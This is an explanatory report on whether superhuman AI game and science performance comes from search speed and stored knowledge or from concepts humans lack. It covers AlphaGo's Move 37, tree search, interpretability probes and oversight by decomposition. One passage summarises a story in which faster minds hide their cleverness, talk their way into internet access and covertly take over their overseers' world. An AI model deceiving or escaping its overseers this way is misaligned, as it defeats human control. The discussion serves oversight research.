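# Does superhuman AI performance come from speed and knowledge, or from new concepts?

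## What the question asks, and how the machines work

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at chess since the late 1990s and at Go since 2016. Newer systems predict the shapes of proteins and prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove. In this report, "superhuman" means better than the best human experts at a defined task, however narrow. Researchers disagree about where the advantage comes from. Some think these systems do what a good expert does, only faster and with far more stored knowledge. Others think the systems also use ideas that no person has. The two views are harder to tell apart than they sound, as a single move in a game of Go shows.

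### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, played the second of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. On move 37 AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. David Silver, who was there with DeepMind's team, recalls in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players suspected the operator of misplacing the stone. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply, and lost the game. In a post on Google's blog after the match, DeepMind estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of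 playing the move.

The main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program than AlphaGo, doubts that lack of time would have kept a person from finding Move 37. Time in the match was limited. Each player had two hours plus a few one-minute overtime periods, and both used up the two hours, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), the running report on the match by DeepMind's chief executive. But in a reply to the online question *What was so great about Move 37*, the KataGo developer points out that the variations after the move are fairly plain and tactically simple. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will turn out well 50 to 100 moves later, which neither people nor programs can calculate. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before examining any continuation.

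Knowing more facts might have helped AlphaGo, which learned from human games and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. A professional who played five games a day for forty years would play 73,000. But AlphaGo can't have used its extra experience like a reference book, because a position in the middle of a Go game has almost certainly never occurred before. What it learned had to carry over to new positions, which makes it look more like an idea than a fact. The KataGo developer calls it intuition and places it on a continuum with the human intuition that lets top professionals find moves strong amateurs would never consider.

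Move 37 was a good move, but somewhat less important than its fame suggests. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive. But according to KataGo's developer, the evaluation hardly shifts around move 37, Lee's answer was fine, and both players had other options about as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have played one other exchange and then the same move. Analysis by modern engines is the better evidence here because they are stronger than anyone who was in the room. The 1-in-10,000 figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, since DeepMind gave the same odds for Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game. Lee found that move during play, with the clock running, so rarity alone can't show that an idea is beyond people.

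### Where an advantage could come from

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, a new way of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people do not have. They group the last two as "super-human knowledge", which suits their aim of extracting such knowledge from a chess program and teaching it to grandmasters. The two are worth separating here, because an expert who learns that two familiar ideas combine in an unfamiliar way has much less to learn than one who is missing an idea altogether.

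The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a different distinction, among three kinds of superintelligence, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster; Bostrom notes that electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Bostrom was describing general minds. In the EA Forum's wording of his definition, a collective superintelligence has to outstrip everything existing "across many very general domains", whereas AlphaGo could only play Go. His distinctions still apply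 to a narrow task. A program has an advantage of speed if it wins by examining more continuations per second, and an advantage of quality if it wins by judging positions by something no player knows.

Bostrom argues that the three forms differ in what they can do directly, but any of them could in time build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. A system whose only advantage is speed may later use that speed to arrive at new ideas. Whether an advantage comes from speed or concepts therefore depends on the system and when it is examined.

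Neither scheme has a separate category for stored knowledge. In this debate, stored knowledge means things a person could have looked up, such as opening manuals, endgame tables and the contents of ten thousand papers. An advantage in knowledge resembles an advantage in speed, since a person with a library and enough years could learn the same things.

### Concepts, steps and a test

"Concept" needs a testable definition. Schut and colleagues define it as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge if it helps to solve a task, and a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to recognise birds they have never seen. In practice, we can recognise a concept when one learner can pass it to another, who then does better on new cases. A machine-only concept is one that a system uses and human experts do not have.

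The "unit" half of the definition is hard to apply to move 37. KataGo's judgement carries over to new positions, but that doesn't show whether it consists of a few compact ideas that nobody has named or a vast number of small adjustments with no compact idea behind them. A player could hope to learn the compact ideas, but the small adjustments might be impossible to teach, even though no single one is strange.

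The basic unit for checking is the human-checkable step, a part of an argument or calculation that a competent person can judge right or wrong without help. Decomposition means breaking a result into such steps that together establish it. A written proof is the standard example.

The test for every system discussed below is whether a competent person with unlimited time, paper and reference books could verify the output, and whether that person could have found it. The answers can differ. Someone factoring 8,633 by hand might have to try 24 primes, ending with 89, but could verify that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication. Move 37 may instead be easier to find than to verify. A professional with slightly different instincts could have played it, but possibly no one could demonstrate step by step that it was good. Professionals do have partial methods. The commentary in DeepMind's *AlphaGo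 vs AlphaGo* analyzes another startling move using tewari, a traditional method of replaying the same stones in a different order to see which are wasted. Tewari can give reasons to think a move is good, but not a proof.

If we take unlimited time literally, the test is too easy to pass. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described digital computers as machines meant to carry out anything a human clerk could do with fixed rules and an endless supply of paper. So a patient clerk could work through every multiplication inside KataGo's network and confirm that it gives move 37 a probability of 25%. A human could check each step, but the steps together would establish only what the network computes, not whether the move is good, so they don't count as a decomposition of the claim "this is a good move". The clerk could settle that claim by playing out every possible continuation,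 but Go has around 10^170 positions. A "yes" on the test therefore means little without a rough count of the steps.

The answer matters because people have to oversee these systems using human concepts. If a result can be broken into steps people understand, a slow overseer can check the steps or use a method such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. If the result depends on concepts people don't have, the overseer must either learn them or trust the system's track record.

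### Trees, evaluations and search

A game tree has the current position at its root, a branch for every legal move, a further branch for every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. A typical chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million possible sequences of four moves. No program can search to the end of the tree except in simple positions, so it stops partway and applies an evaluation, a number that estimates how good the position is.

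Search examines possible continuations before choosing a move, working backwards from those numbers. Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black's two replies lead to positions that White wins 70% and 30% of the time. After B, they lead to positions that White wins 50% and 60% of the time. Black will pick whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth 30% and B is worth 50%, and White should play B. Deeper search and better evaluation both make a program stronger, so strength alone doesn't show which of them a program has. A superhuman program can also fall short of perfect play. Husna (2024) compared KataGo with exact solutions of Go endgames and found that it struggled to match a perfect solver.

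Early chess programs used evaluations written by people, while AlphaGo learned its own. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes two neural networks, a policy network that selects promising moves and a value network that predicts the winner. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from the rules alone, has a single network that outputs both a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates who will win. A network without search chooses its move from one pass over the position, for instance by playing the move with the highest policy probability.

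Monte Carlo tree search is the procedure that connects these outputs to a choice of move. The program starts with a tree containing only the current position and repeats four steps, hundreds or many thousands of times:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the best current score, then the best branch from there, until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
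2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree, and the policy output gives each legal move there a starting probability.
3. Evaluation. The value output estimates who is winning. AlphaGo averaged this with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game; AlphaZero dropped the play-outs.
4. Backup. The program carries the estimate back up the path it followed, updating the average value and the visit count of every move along the way.

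When time runs out, the program plays the move at the root with the most visits. The score used in selection is, in AlphaZero's version and slightly simplified,

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ its policy probability, $n$ the number of visits to the move, $N$ the number of visits to all moves from that position, and $c$ a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising and have had little attention, and it shrinks as the visits mount up.

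Suppose $c = 1$ and there are only two moves. Move A has a policy probability of 0.60, 99 visits and an average value of 0.52, so its score is 0.52 + 0.06 = 0.58. Move B has one visit, with a value of 0.55. If B's policy probability is 0.05, its score is 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.80, and the search visits B next. If B's policy probability is 0.0001, DeepMind's figure for a human playing move 37, its score is only 0.5505. The search then stays with A and, if A's average doesn't change, won't return to B until the total reaches about 375 visits. A low policy probability can therefore keep the search from returning to a good move for a long time, though it will eventually return if the move's value is high enough.

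Bailey (2017) gives roughly this explanation of move 37 in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, based on DeepMind's technical paper. The policy network that guided the search had learned from human games, so it must have rated the move as very unlikely. The value network had learned from self-play, and its high estimate must have outweighed the low probability. Bailey also found no guarantee in the paper that the search tries every legal move, so AlphaGo might have missed this one. On this account, search mattered in 2016, but the recent KataGo network favours the same move without any search.

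The two accounts fit together because of how programs of the AlphaZero type learn. After each self-play game, training adjusts the network's policy output, its first guess at good moves, towards the visit counts that the search produced. After some rounds of training, that first guess includes moves the search once needed thousands of visits to find. The next search starts from the better guess and finds something further. So a move first found by calculation can later be found by judgement. Even a network playing without search therefore uses the results of much past searching, which complicates any attempt to credit its strength to calculation or judgement alone.

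Go programs' advantage over people doesn't seem to come mainly from exact calculation. According to KataGo's developer, the programs are furthest ahead in quiet positions, where many moves are plausible and the differences between them are slight. They are weakest in sharp tactical fights, where exact calculation decides the outcome, and professionals still occasionally out-calculate them there.

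Experiments on search usually report their results as Elo ratings. The Elo rating is a scale of playing strength on which only differences carry meaning. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. For a gap of 200 points, $10^{-0.5}$ is about 0.316, so $E$ = 1/1.316, or 0.76. The stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. Ratings from separate pools of players, such as human tournaments and engine-only leagues, do not line up exactly unless the pools have played each other.

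### Looking inside a network

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. Anything a chess network computes about a position before producing its policy and value outputs has to be present in these activations somehow. Individual activations rarely correspond to anything a player would recognise, so researchers more often look for directions. A direction is a weighted sum of many activations, and the sum rises and falls with some property of the position. Schut and colleagues call it a strong assumption that concepts take this linear form, but say a surprising amount of evidence supports it. A method that relies on this assumption will miss any concept the network stores in another way.

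A probe tests for a property the researcher chose in advance. To find out whether a chess network represents "White's king is under threat", a researcher labels several thousand positions yes or no, runs the network on each, and records the activations at one layer. A simple model, often just a weighted sum with a cut-off, then learns to predict the label from those activations. If it predicts well on positions it has not seen, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form. The researcher also needs a control, such as the same probe trained on the raw board, because the probe may be computing the property itself. Even a successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information to choose a move. Because the labels come from people or from rules that people wrote, a probe is much better at finding human concepts in a machine than at finding concepts only the machine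 has.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a set of features. It might convert 1,000 activations into 16,000 features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, then try to rebuild the original 1,000 numbers from the few dozen that are active. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and the total amount of feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder towards a large dictionary of features that uses only a few at a time. A researcher then collects the positions that activate a given feature most strongly and tries to work out what they have in common. Some features match familiar ideas. One that matches nothing familiar might be a machine-only concept or an accident of the dictionary's size and training. To tell which, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the original network plays differently, or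 test whether another learner can pick it up and use it.

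## The case that the advantage is speed, search and stored knowledge

People who credit the machines' success to speed and memory usually begin with chess, because chess programmers spent decades increasing one quantity at a time and observing the effect. In older programs, people wrote the formula that evaluates positions. If two copies of such a program play each other and one looks one ply (one move by one side) further ahead, any difference in results comes from search alone.

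### Engines that won by looking further

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories ran this experiment on Belle, a purpose-built chess machine. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, Belle could examine 160,000 positions per second by 1980. Thompson matched versions of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply, at depths from 3 to 8, and in 1982 reported an average gain of 246 Elo points per ply. A second experiment in 1983, at depths from 4 to 9, gave 217. The deeper version had no chess knowledge that its opponent lacked. Thompson roughly extrapolated that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

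Belle's figures are uncertain because each pairing played only 20 games. By the method that Heinz (2000) applied to all the early experiments in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, a version that scored 15 out of 20 could be anywhere from about 40 to 480 rating points stronger. Heinz then ran 14,650 games between versions of a commercial program, Fritz 6, that searched one ply apart. Going from 5 plies to 6 added 159 points, and going from 11 to 12 added 84. The gains over all seven steps total 880 points, so depth still mattered a great deal, but each extra ply added less at greater depths than at shallow ones. At greater depths, the deeper version also won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses hardly changed.

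The gain from doubling a program's speed has also shrunk, from an estimated 50 rating points to about 30 over ten years, according to *The New Chess World Champion* (2014). The paper attributes part of the progress in computer chess to better algorithms.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, is the most famous product of this tradition. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that it averaged 126 million positions per second in the longer searches of the match, with a peak of 330 million. That average was nearly 800 times Belle's speed. In three minutes it examined every line of play to an average depth of 12.2 plies and followed forcing lines further. The average depth was almost exactly where Thompson had put the threshold.

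It also had a lot of stored knowledge. The chips could detect about 8,000 features of a position, built from standard chess ideas such as king safety, pinned pieces and passed pawns. One rule concerned rooks, which are usually weak behind their own pawns. If the pawn in front could move out of the way by capturing an enemy pawn, the rook received about half the credit it would get with no pawn there. Campbell and colleagues call this rule critically important in the second game. The machine also had a database of 700,000 games and tables giving the result of every ending with five or fewer pieces.

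Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov the year before, when it was perhaps half as fast. The team decided that its search was already acceptable and spent most of the months between the matches on the evaluation, with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin as sparring partner and consultant. So the crude version of the view, that only speed counts, doesn't fit even its best example. The fuller version fits very well, since human chess ideas, a large library and an enormous search account for everything Deep Blue did. But Deep Blue isn't evidence of whether the same is true of programs like AlphaZero, which learned their own evaluations.

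### Human mastery as stored patterns

The second part of the case comes from psychological research on grandmasters. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud, and found that even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations before choosing a move. World-class players didn't examine many more than weaker experts did, but they turned to the good moves sooner. Gobet reports in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that de Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

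Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, studied what chess players see when they look at a position. They asked three players, from novice to master, to copy a position that stayed in view and to rebuild one from memory after seeing it for five seconds. They used glances back at the board in the first task, and long pauses in the second, to identify where one group of pieces, or "chunk", ended and the next began. Simon and his colleagues estimated, to an order of magnitude, that a master's memory holds 50,000 chunks. Masters are far better than novices at rebuilding positions from real games, but nearly all of that advantage disappears when the experimenter places the pieces at random, so masters don't simply have better memories.

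On this theory, a chunk also brings possible moves to mind. According to *Expert Chess Memory*, this is why masters can usually choose well with only moderate look-ahead. Gobet built a computer model based on this idea. With 150,000 chunks, roughly as many as a grandmaster has, the model generates 23% of its candidate moves from chunks and 62% from templates, which are larger patterns with slots for details that vary. The other 15% come from general rules of thumb.

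This looks much like a game network's policy output guiding a search. If a grandmaster's skill consists of a large store of patterns and a small search, then a machine with a larger store and a larger search differs from a grandmaster in degree, much as a grandmaster differs from a club player. Nobody thinks grandmasters have a kind of thought that club players couldn't in principle acquire.

I think this is the most persuasive part of the case, but it leaves a gap. Chunking theory describes how much a master has stored, and a machine's larger store might include patterns that no master has. Whether those patterns count as "more knowledge" or "machine-only concepts" depends on whether a person could learn them. The word "moderate" also needs care, because when Campitelli and Gobet gave players complex positions, strong masters searched much more than earlier studies had found, sometimes ten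 times as much. Still, a thousand continuations is far fewer than the roughly 20 billion positions Deep Blue could examine in three minutes.

### What grandmasters lose when short of time

If grandmasters choose moves mainly by recognizing familiar patterns, reducing their thinking time should weaken their play only modestly. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon tested this in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), using matches in which Kasparov played between four and eight strong opponents at once. He performed at a rating of 2646 in those matches, compared with his usual 2750, a difference they called slight.

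Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas disagreed about the word in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), pointing out that losing 100 points would have dropped Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth. They also found, in games from an online chess server and world championship matches, that the skill gap between two players predicted the result less well as time limits got tighter. That suggests strong players rely on slow thinking at least as much as weak ones do. Burns had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), where results in five-minute games accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. But that correlation shows only that fast games rank players in much the same order as their ratings do, which could be true even if everyone played far worse.

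Counting mistakes is more direct. Chabris and Hearst compared grandmasters' slow games with rapid ones and found that serious blunders rose from 5.02 to 6.85 per 1,000 moves. Gobet replied that the players made only 36.5% more blunders with less than a sixth of the time, a smaller increase than one would expect if search were the key to their skill. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, counted small errors too. They studied 20 grandmasters who had played both slow and blitz tournaments in Wijk aan Zee, and measured how much worse each move was than a chess program's choice. The average loss rose from 0.20 of a pawn at three minutes per move to 0.38 at seven and a half seconds.

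In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) examined more than 215,000 professional moves and found that players were less likely to have found the best move when they had thought for longer. In slow games, each extra minute was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in the chance of finding it. This seems to count against the view that the advantage is speed, but the likely reason is that players think longest when they are stuck. With thinking time held equal, players who had more time left on the clock chose better moves.

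A grandmaster given 1/24 of the time makes errors about twice as large. Gobet takes modest losses like this as evidence that players rely on recognition more than search, but engines search, and their losses are modest too. If playing six opponents at once cut Kasparov's time per game to a sixth, his time was halved about 2.6 times, and his loss of 104 points works out to about 40 per halving. Engines lose between 30 and 50. The comparison is rough, since playing six people at once is tiring in other ways, but it fits the view that the same curve relates thinking time to strength in people and machines.

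### Universal explainers and small pieces of thought

The physicist David Deutsch makes a more general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In the theory of computation, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory, and so can Turing's clerk with endless paper. No machine can therefore carry out a computation that people could not, in principle, carry out themselves. Deutsch also claims that people are universal explainers, which means that by guessing at explanations and criticising them, they can come to understand anything that can be understood. On his view, if another mind could grasp an explanation that we could not, it could only be because it had more speed or memory, and technology can extend ours. He considers the belief that human reason can never understand some parts of the world little different from belief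 in the supernatural.

The weak point is the step from running a program to understanding it. A clerk who works through KataGo's multiplications runs the program but learns nothing about Go. Deutsch doesn't claim otherwise, and treats the ability to explain as a separate kind of universality. The main argument for it is that nobody has found a principled place to draw a boundary. That makes it a reasonable conjecture, but not a theorem like the universality of computers. It also concerns what people could eventually understand, so Deutsch could be entirely right even if an engine today uses a concept that no person will have for fifty years.

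The factored cognition hypothesis is the bolder claim that people can split very hard thinking into small, mostly independent pieces, each of which an ordinary person could do in a short time without seeing the rest. It comes from work by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and by Ought, a non-profit research organisation. In Christiano's idealised version, a person answering a question can pass sub-questions to copies of themselves, who can do the same. If everyone asks ten sub-questions and this continues for six levels, there are a million copies at the bottom level. At 15 minutes each, that level alone takes 250,000 hours of work, or about 125 working years.

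A game-tree search can be divided up in this way. To choose between White's two moves in the earlier example, four people could each judge one final position, two more could each pick Black's better reply to one of White's moves, and a seventh could compare the results. None of them needs to understand the whole search. But if the first four judge their positions poorly, the answer will be poor unless the tree goes much deeper.

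Chunking theory shows why Deutsch's argument should be kept separate from factored cognition. Deutsch allows a person decades to learn. In factored cognition, a worker with 15 minutes can't learn 50,000 patterns, so the knowledge has to be in a reference book or in the way the question has been divided. Someone could therefore accept Deutsch's argument and still think that factored cognition fails. Several proposals for overseeing AI, discussed later with checking by slower human steps, depend on the factored cognition hypothesis.

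### All the grandmasters, a day per move

Suppose all the world's grandmasters, about 2,000 people, play as one team against a top engine. The team gets a day for each move, and the engine gets three minutes. The grandmasters may use boards, notes and books, but no computers. If the engine's advantage is only speed and stored knowledge, the team should close most of the gap.

Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, examined around 700,000 positions per second and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. It then lost to Mike Valvo in a correspondence match, where players have days to think. Campbell and colleagues concluded that Valvo had searched significantly deeper than their machine, and the loss helped persuade them to make Deep Blue's search more selective.

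Engines are now far stronger, and a rough calculation suggests that a day would not be enough. A day is 480 times as long as three minutes, or nearly nine doublings. At Kasparov's 40 points per doubling, that adds about 360 points, which would bring a player of his strength to around 3,100. Komodo 8, a leading engine of 2014, was already near 3,300 on several rating lists, though engine and human ratings aren't exactly comparable. The calculation is generous in assuming that the ninth doubling helps as much as the first, but it leaves out whatever the other 1,999 players would add. *The New Chess World Champion* notes that chess programs gain only about 60–65% from each doubling of processor cores, and a human team would probably gain less because its members have to persuade one another. The team would probably win very few games but draw many, because careful play can secure a draw in chess.

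The main objection to the speed view is that it can't be disproved if people are allowed unlimited time. After a defeat, a believer could ask for a week per move, then a year. That a person could do something in principle doesn't show how much time and effort it would take, or whether anyone could hold the result in mind. Gobet, who is otherwise sympathetic to the idea of mastery as stored patterns, says that computers can make up for missing knowledge with massive search but people cannot. If all 2,000 grandmasters examined one position per second around the clock, they would cover fewer positions in a day than Deep Blue did in a second and a half.

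The reply is that the team wouldn't play that way. Valvo didn't beat Deep Thought by examining more positions, and people can use knowledge in place of search, just as machines use search in place of knowledge. Nor would any one person have to follow the whole search. Deep Blue divided its search among many parts, with one processor searching the top of the tree, 29 others taking over the positions it reached, and 480 chips searching the last few plies. A team could also divide the work of applying knowledge. A clerk comparing a position with a book of 50,000 patterns, at one per second, would need about 14 hours. If a search covered 100 positions, a hundred clerks could take one each and finish within a day.

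This answers the point about memory better than the point about cost. It works if somebody can write the patterns down. Humans could accumulate enough experience, since 2,000 professionals playing five games a day for forty years would get through 146 million games, more than AlphaGo played against itself in training. But AlphaGo's games all trained the same program, while each professional would develop separate instincts. The professionals could combine these only by explaining to one another what they had learned, and strong players have never put into words a good part of what they know about quiet positions.

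## The case that the advantage includes concepts humans lack

If strong Go players can't put into words much of what they know about quiet positions, a program could easily have learned things about those positions that no player knows. People who credit machines with more than speed and memory claim either that machines have concepts people lack but could learn, or that some machine concepts are beyond any person. Writers often fail to distinguish these claims, although their consequences are very different. An overseer could study a learnable concept, which would stop being exclusive to machines once human experts had it, but study won't help with a concept that no person can learn.

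### Concepts that people could learn

The usual picture of the view that humans can learn a machine's concepts comes from Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), she draws two overlapping circles, H for what humans know and M for what a machine knows. The part of M outside H, written M − H, is what only the machine knows. She compares it to the Korean word *jeong*, which means a bond between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. A foreigner can learn the word, but only by also learning a good deal about Korean culture.

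Kim puts move 37 in M − H. She says players may be able to explain it afterwards in pages of detail but still don't quite know how to generalize it. That objection is sound if a concept is something that helps with new cases. Schut and colleagues, including Kim, count new combinations of familiar ideas as superhuman knowledge, so a move can also come from M − H when a grandmaster knows every idea in it. They suspect that people learn early which ideas matter in which positions, whereas AlphaZero learned without those habits.

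One reason to expect M − H to contain something is that AlphaZero never saw a human game, so only the game could have pushed it towards human ideas. Kim also points to the failure of earlier attempts to explain networks in human terms. She and her colleagues examined tools that highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relies on. When they randomized a trained network's weights, which made its answers meaningless, the highlights looked almost the same as before. Kim attributes the failure to researchers pretending that M was the same as H. But a tool that gives nearly the same output for a trained network and a scrambled one would be useless even if every concept in the network were human, so the result discredits the tools but doesn't show what they missed.

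Schut and colleagues suggest that some of what AlphaZero knows and humans don't may fall within the best chess players' "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help from someone more capable. These players are very good at generalizing from a few positions and might not need new words for what they see. The idea is also easy to test in chess, since ratings identify the experts and a quiz shows whether they have improved. In medicine, as Kim notes, good doctors disagree, so it's harder to know whom to teach or whether the lesson worked.

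A language model might do some of the teaching itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that the model give examples of a concept and write quizzes to find gaps in a person's understanding. The person then has to predict whether the concept applies to a new chess position. The proposal defines "machine concept" broadly, as any property whose value is determined by some function of the machine, so the firing of a single neuron counts. A player could also learn to predict the machine's label without playing any better, so a fair test would require both accurate predictions and better play.

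Deutsch could accept everything so far, since he thinks people can understand anything that can be understood. The view that humans lack these concepts but can learn them still differs from the view that the advantage is speed, because it implies that extra thinking time alone won't be enough for humans to match the AI. Two thousand grandmasters with a day per move might all overlook an idea that none of them had encountered before.

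Asked whether human knowledge (H) could expand far enough to cover machine knowledge (M), Kim answered that M will never equal H, that there isn't time to learn all of M, and that some of it may be impossible for current human intelligence to understand. Even if people could learn any one machine concept, there could still be far too many for anyone to learn them all, in which case people would have to choose which to learn. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose new words to help people learn machine concepts, but they assume that these concepts differ from human ones and don't try to show it.

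### Arguments that some concepts are beyond people

*That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a well-known story about one civilization outthinking another. In the story, the average human IQ is 140, and the stars begin to flicker once a second in a pattern aimed at Earth. After six or seven weeks people have about four million bits, which form one frame of a picture from another universe. The next frame arrives ten years later. From a handful of frames, physicists work out much of that universe's physics. Later generations hide how clever they are, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and have nanomachines built in the senders' world. By then, half a billion years have passed for the humans and three days for the senders, who never suspect anything.

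That makes the humans about 60 billion times faster, or 6,000 times the gap Bostrom cites between electronics and neurons. Everything they do is recognizably human physics, cryptography and psychology. Yudkowsky's moral is that a better mind would need much less data to think of a theory. He thinks a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its favorite theory, by the third frame of a falling apple. That would be a large advantage, but general relativity is a human idea, so it isn't an example of a concept closed to people. The story does illustrate that a slow overseer can lose completely to a mind even when it could grasp all of that mind's concepts.

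MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, makes several separate claims about checking an AI's outputs. A powerful AI examines options that people don't. People only partly understand the world its outputs affect, so nobody can work out the consequences in advance. Any plan that achieves something people can't already achieve must rely on facts they don't know. Finally, the AI doesn't think in human concepts.

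Only the last of these concerns concepts that only machines have, and it has the least support. Yudkowsky's example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He writes that nobody knows what it is thinking and that its thoughts are very likely alien. The first claim doesn't support the second, because ordinary thoughts can also be unreadable, as in a diary written in cipher.

Yudkowsky's air conditioner example is stronger. He says that someone in the thirteenth century who saw its design wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the design depends on laws of physics they don't know. But a patient teacher could explain to a thirteenth-century scholar that a gas cools as it expands, and the scholar could also switch the machine on to see what it does. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that people can't learn the concept before they have to decide, and that a trial is too dangerous.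 Both could be true of a real-world plan even if people were capable of learning every concept behind it.

But he goes too far when he writes that if people can fully understand an AI's actions in advance, it must be much weaker than humans in that domain. A machine can be far better than people at finding factors, and anyone can still verify that 89 × 97 = 8,633. The claim is more plausible for actions whose effects depend on markets, cells or other people.

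The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to a grasp of that property. Monkeys may grasp properties that are closed to rats, and humans may grasp some that are closed to monkeys. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, for example, though electrons are still real. McGinn sees no reason to assume that this series ends with humans.

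McGinn also describes what closure would feel like. A mind whose every idea had to copy something it had perceived could never think of atoms, but it might notice the events that atoms explain and remain permanently puzzled by them. A Go professional may feel something similar when looking at a program's best moves. But an ordinary unsolved problem feels the same, and McGinn concedes that a long history of failure is at most suggestive of closure. He gives the example of John Locke, who thought the true science of matter was forever beyond humans, and admits that Locke now looks wrong.

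McGinn was writing about consciousness, not machines, and his argument has an important gap even there. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish being unable to produce a true theory of something from having the true theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively. They argue that McGinn sets out to establish the first inability but offers evidence only of the second. If they are right, people could write down a machine's concept, test its predictions and rely on it in practice even if it made no sense to any of them. That would be uncomfortable for an overseer, but much better than having no theory at all.

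### Patterns that predict but that nobody can see

Image classifiers provide some experimental evidence. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a network, often so slightly that people notice nothing. In the standard example, a network labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes two relevant findings by Ilyas and colleagues from 2019. Networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new images well. When the researchers removed fragile features, which slight alterations can change, from the training images, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate. So at least some of these features carry real information about what is in a picture, although people can't see them. Researchers had at first taken the errors to mean that networks had memorized noise in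 their training images.

Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future date, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we should expect later ones to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that favors useful categories. Evolution didn't shape neural networks this way, so they may begin with other categories that predict as well as ours or better. Buckner speculates that networks predict protein folding well because they detect patterns of this kind, spread along the whole protein chain.

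Buckner accepts that some useful features are artifacts, which help with prediction but are produced by the method of observation. For example, you can use a lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light was, but the flare wasn't in the scene. Other features are real even though humans can't perceive them. Birds with a fourth type of color receptor see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. A strange feature inside a network could be of either kind. To tell which, Buckner suggests looking for the same feature with several very different methods and checking whether acting on it in the world changes the outcome.

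These features are stronger evidence than an analogy with rats and monkeys, because they demonstrably improve a network's answers. In a sense, they also transfer to other networks, since an image that fools one network often gets the same wrong label from others. But a feature might count as a concept for networks and not for people, so anyone who claims that a concept is teachable has to specify who or what can learn it.

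It's less clear that people can't understand the features. People can't see ultraviolet light either, but physicists understand it with the help of instruments. The features also aren't always as alien as they look. Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people nonsense images that had fooled classifiers, and Buckner reports that people guessed the machine's label well above chance for most of the images.

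### Representations with no human counterpart

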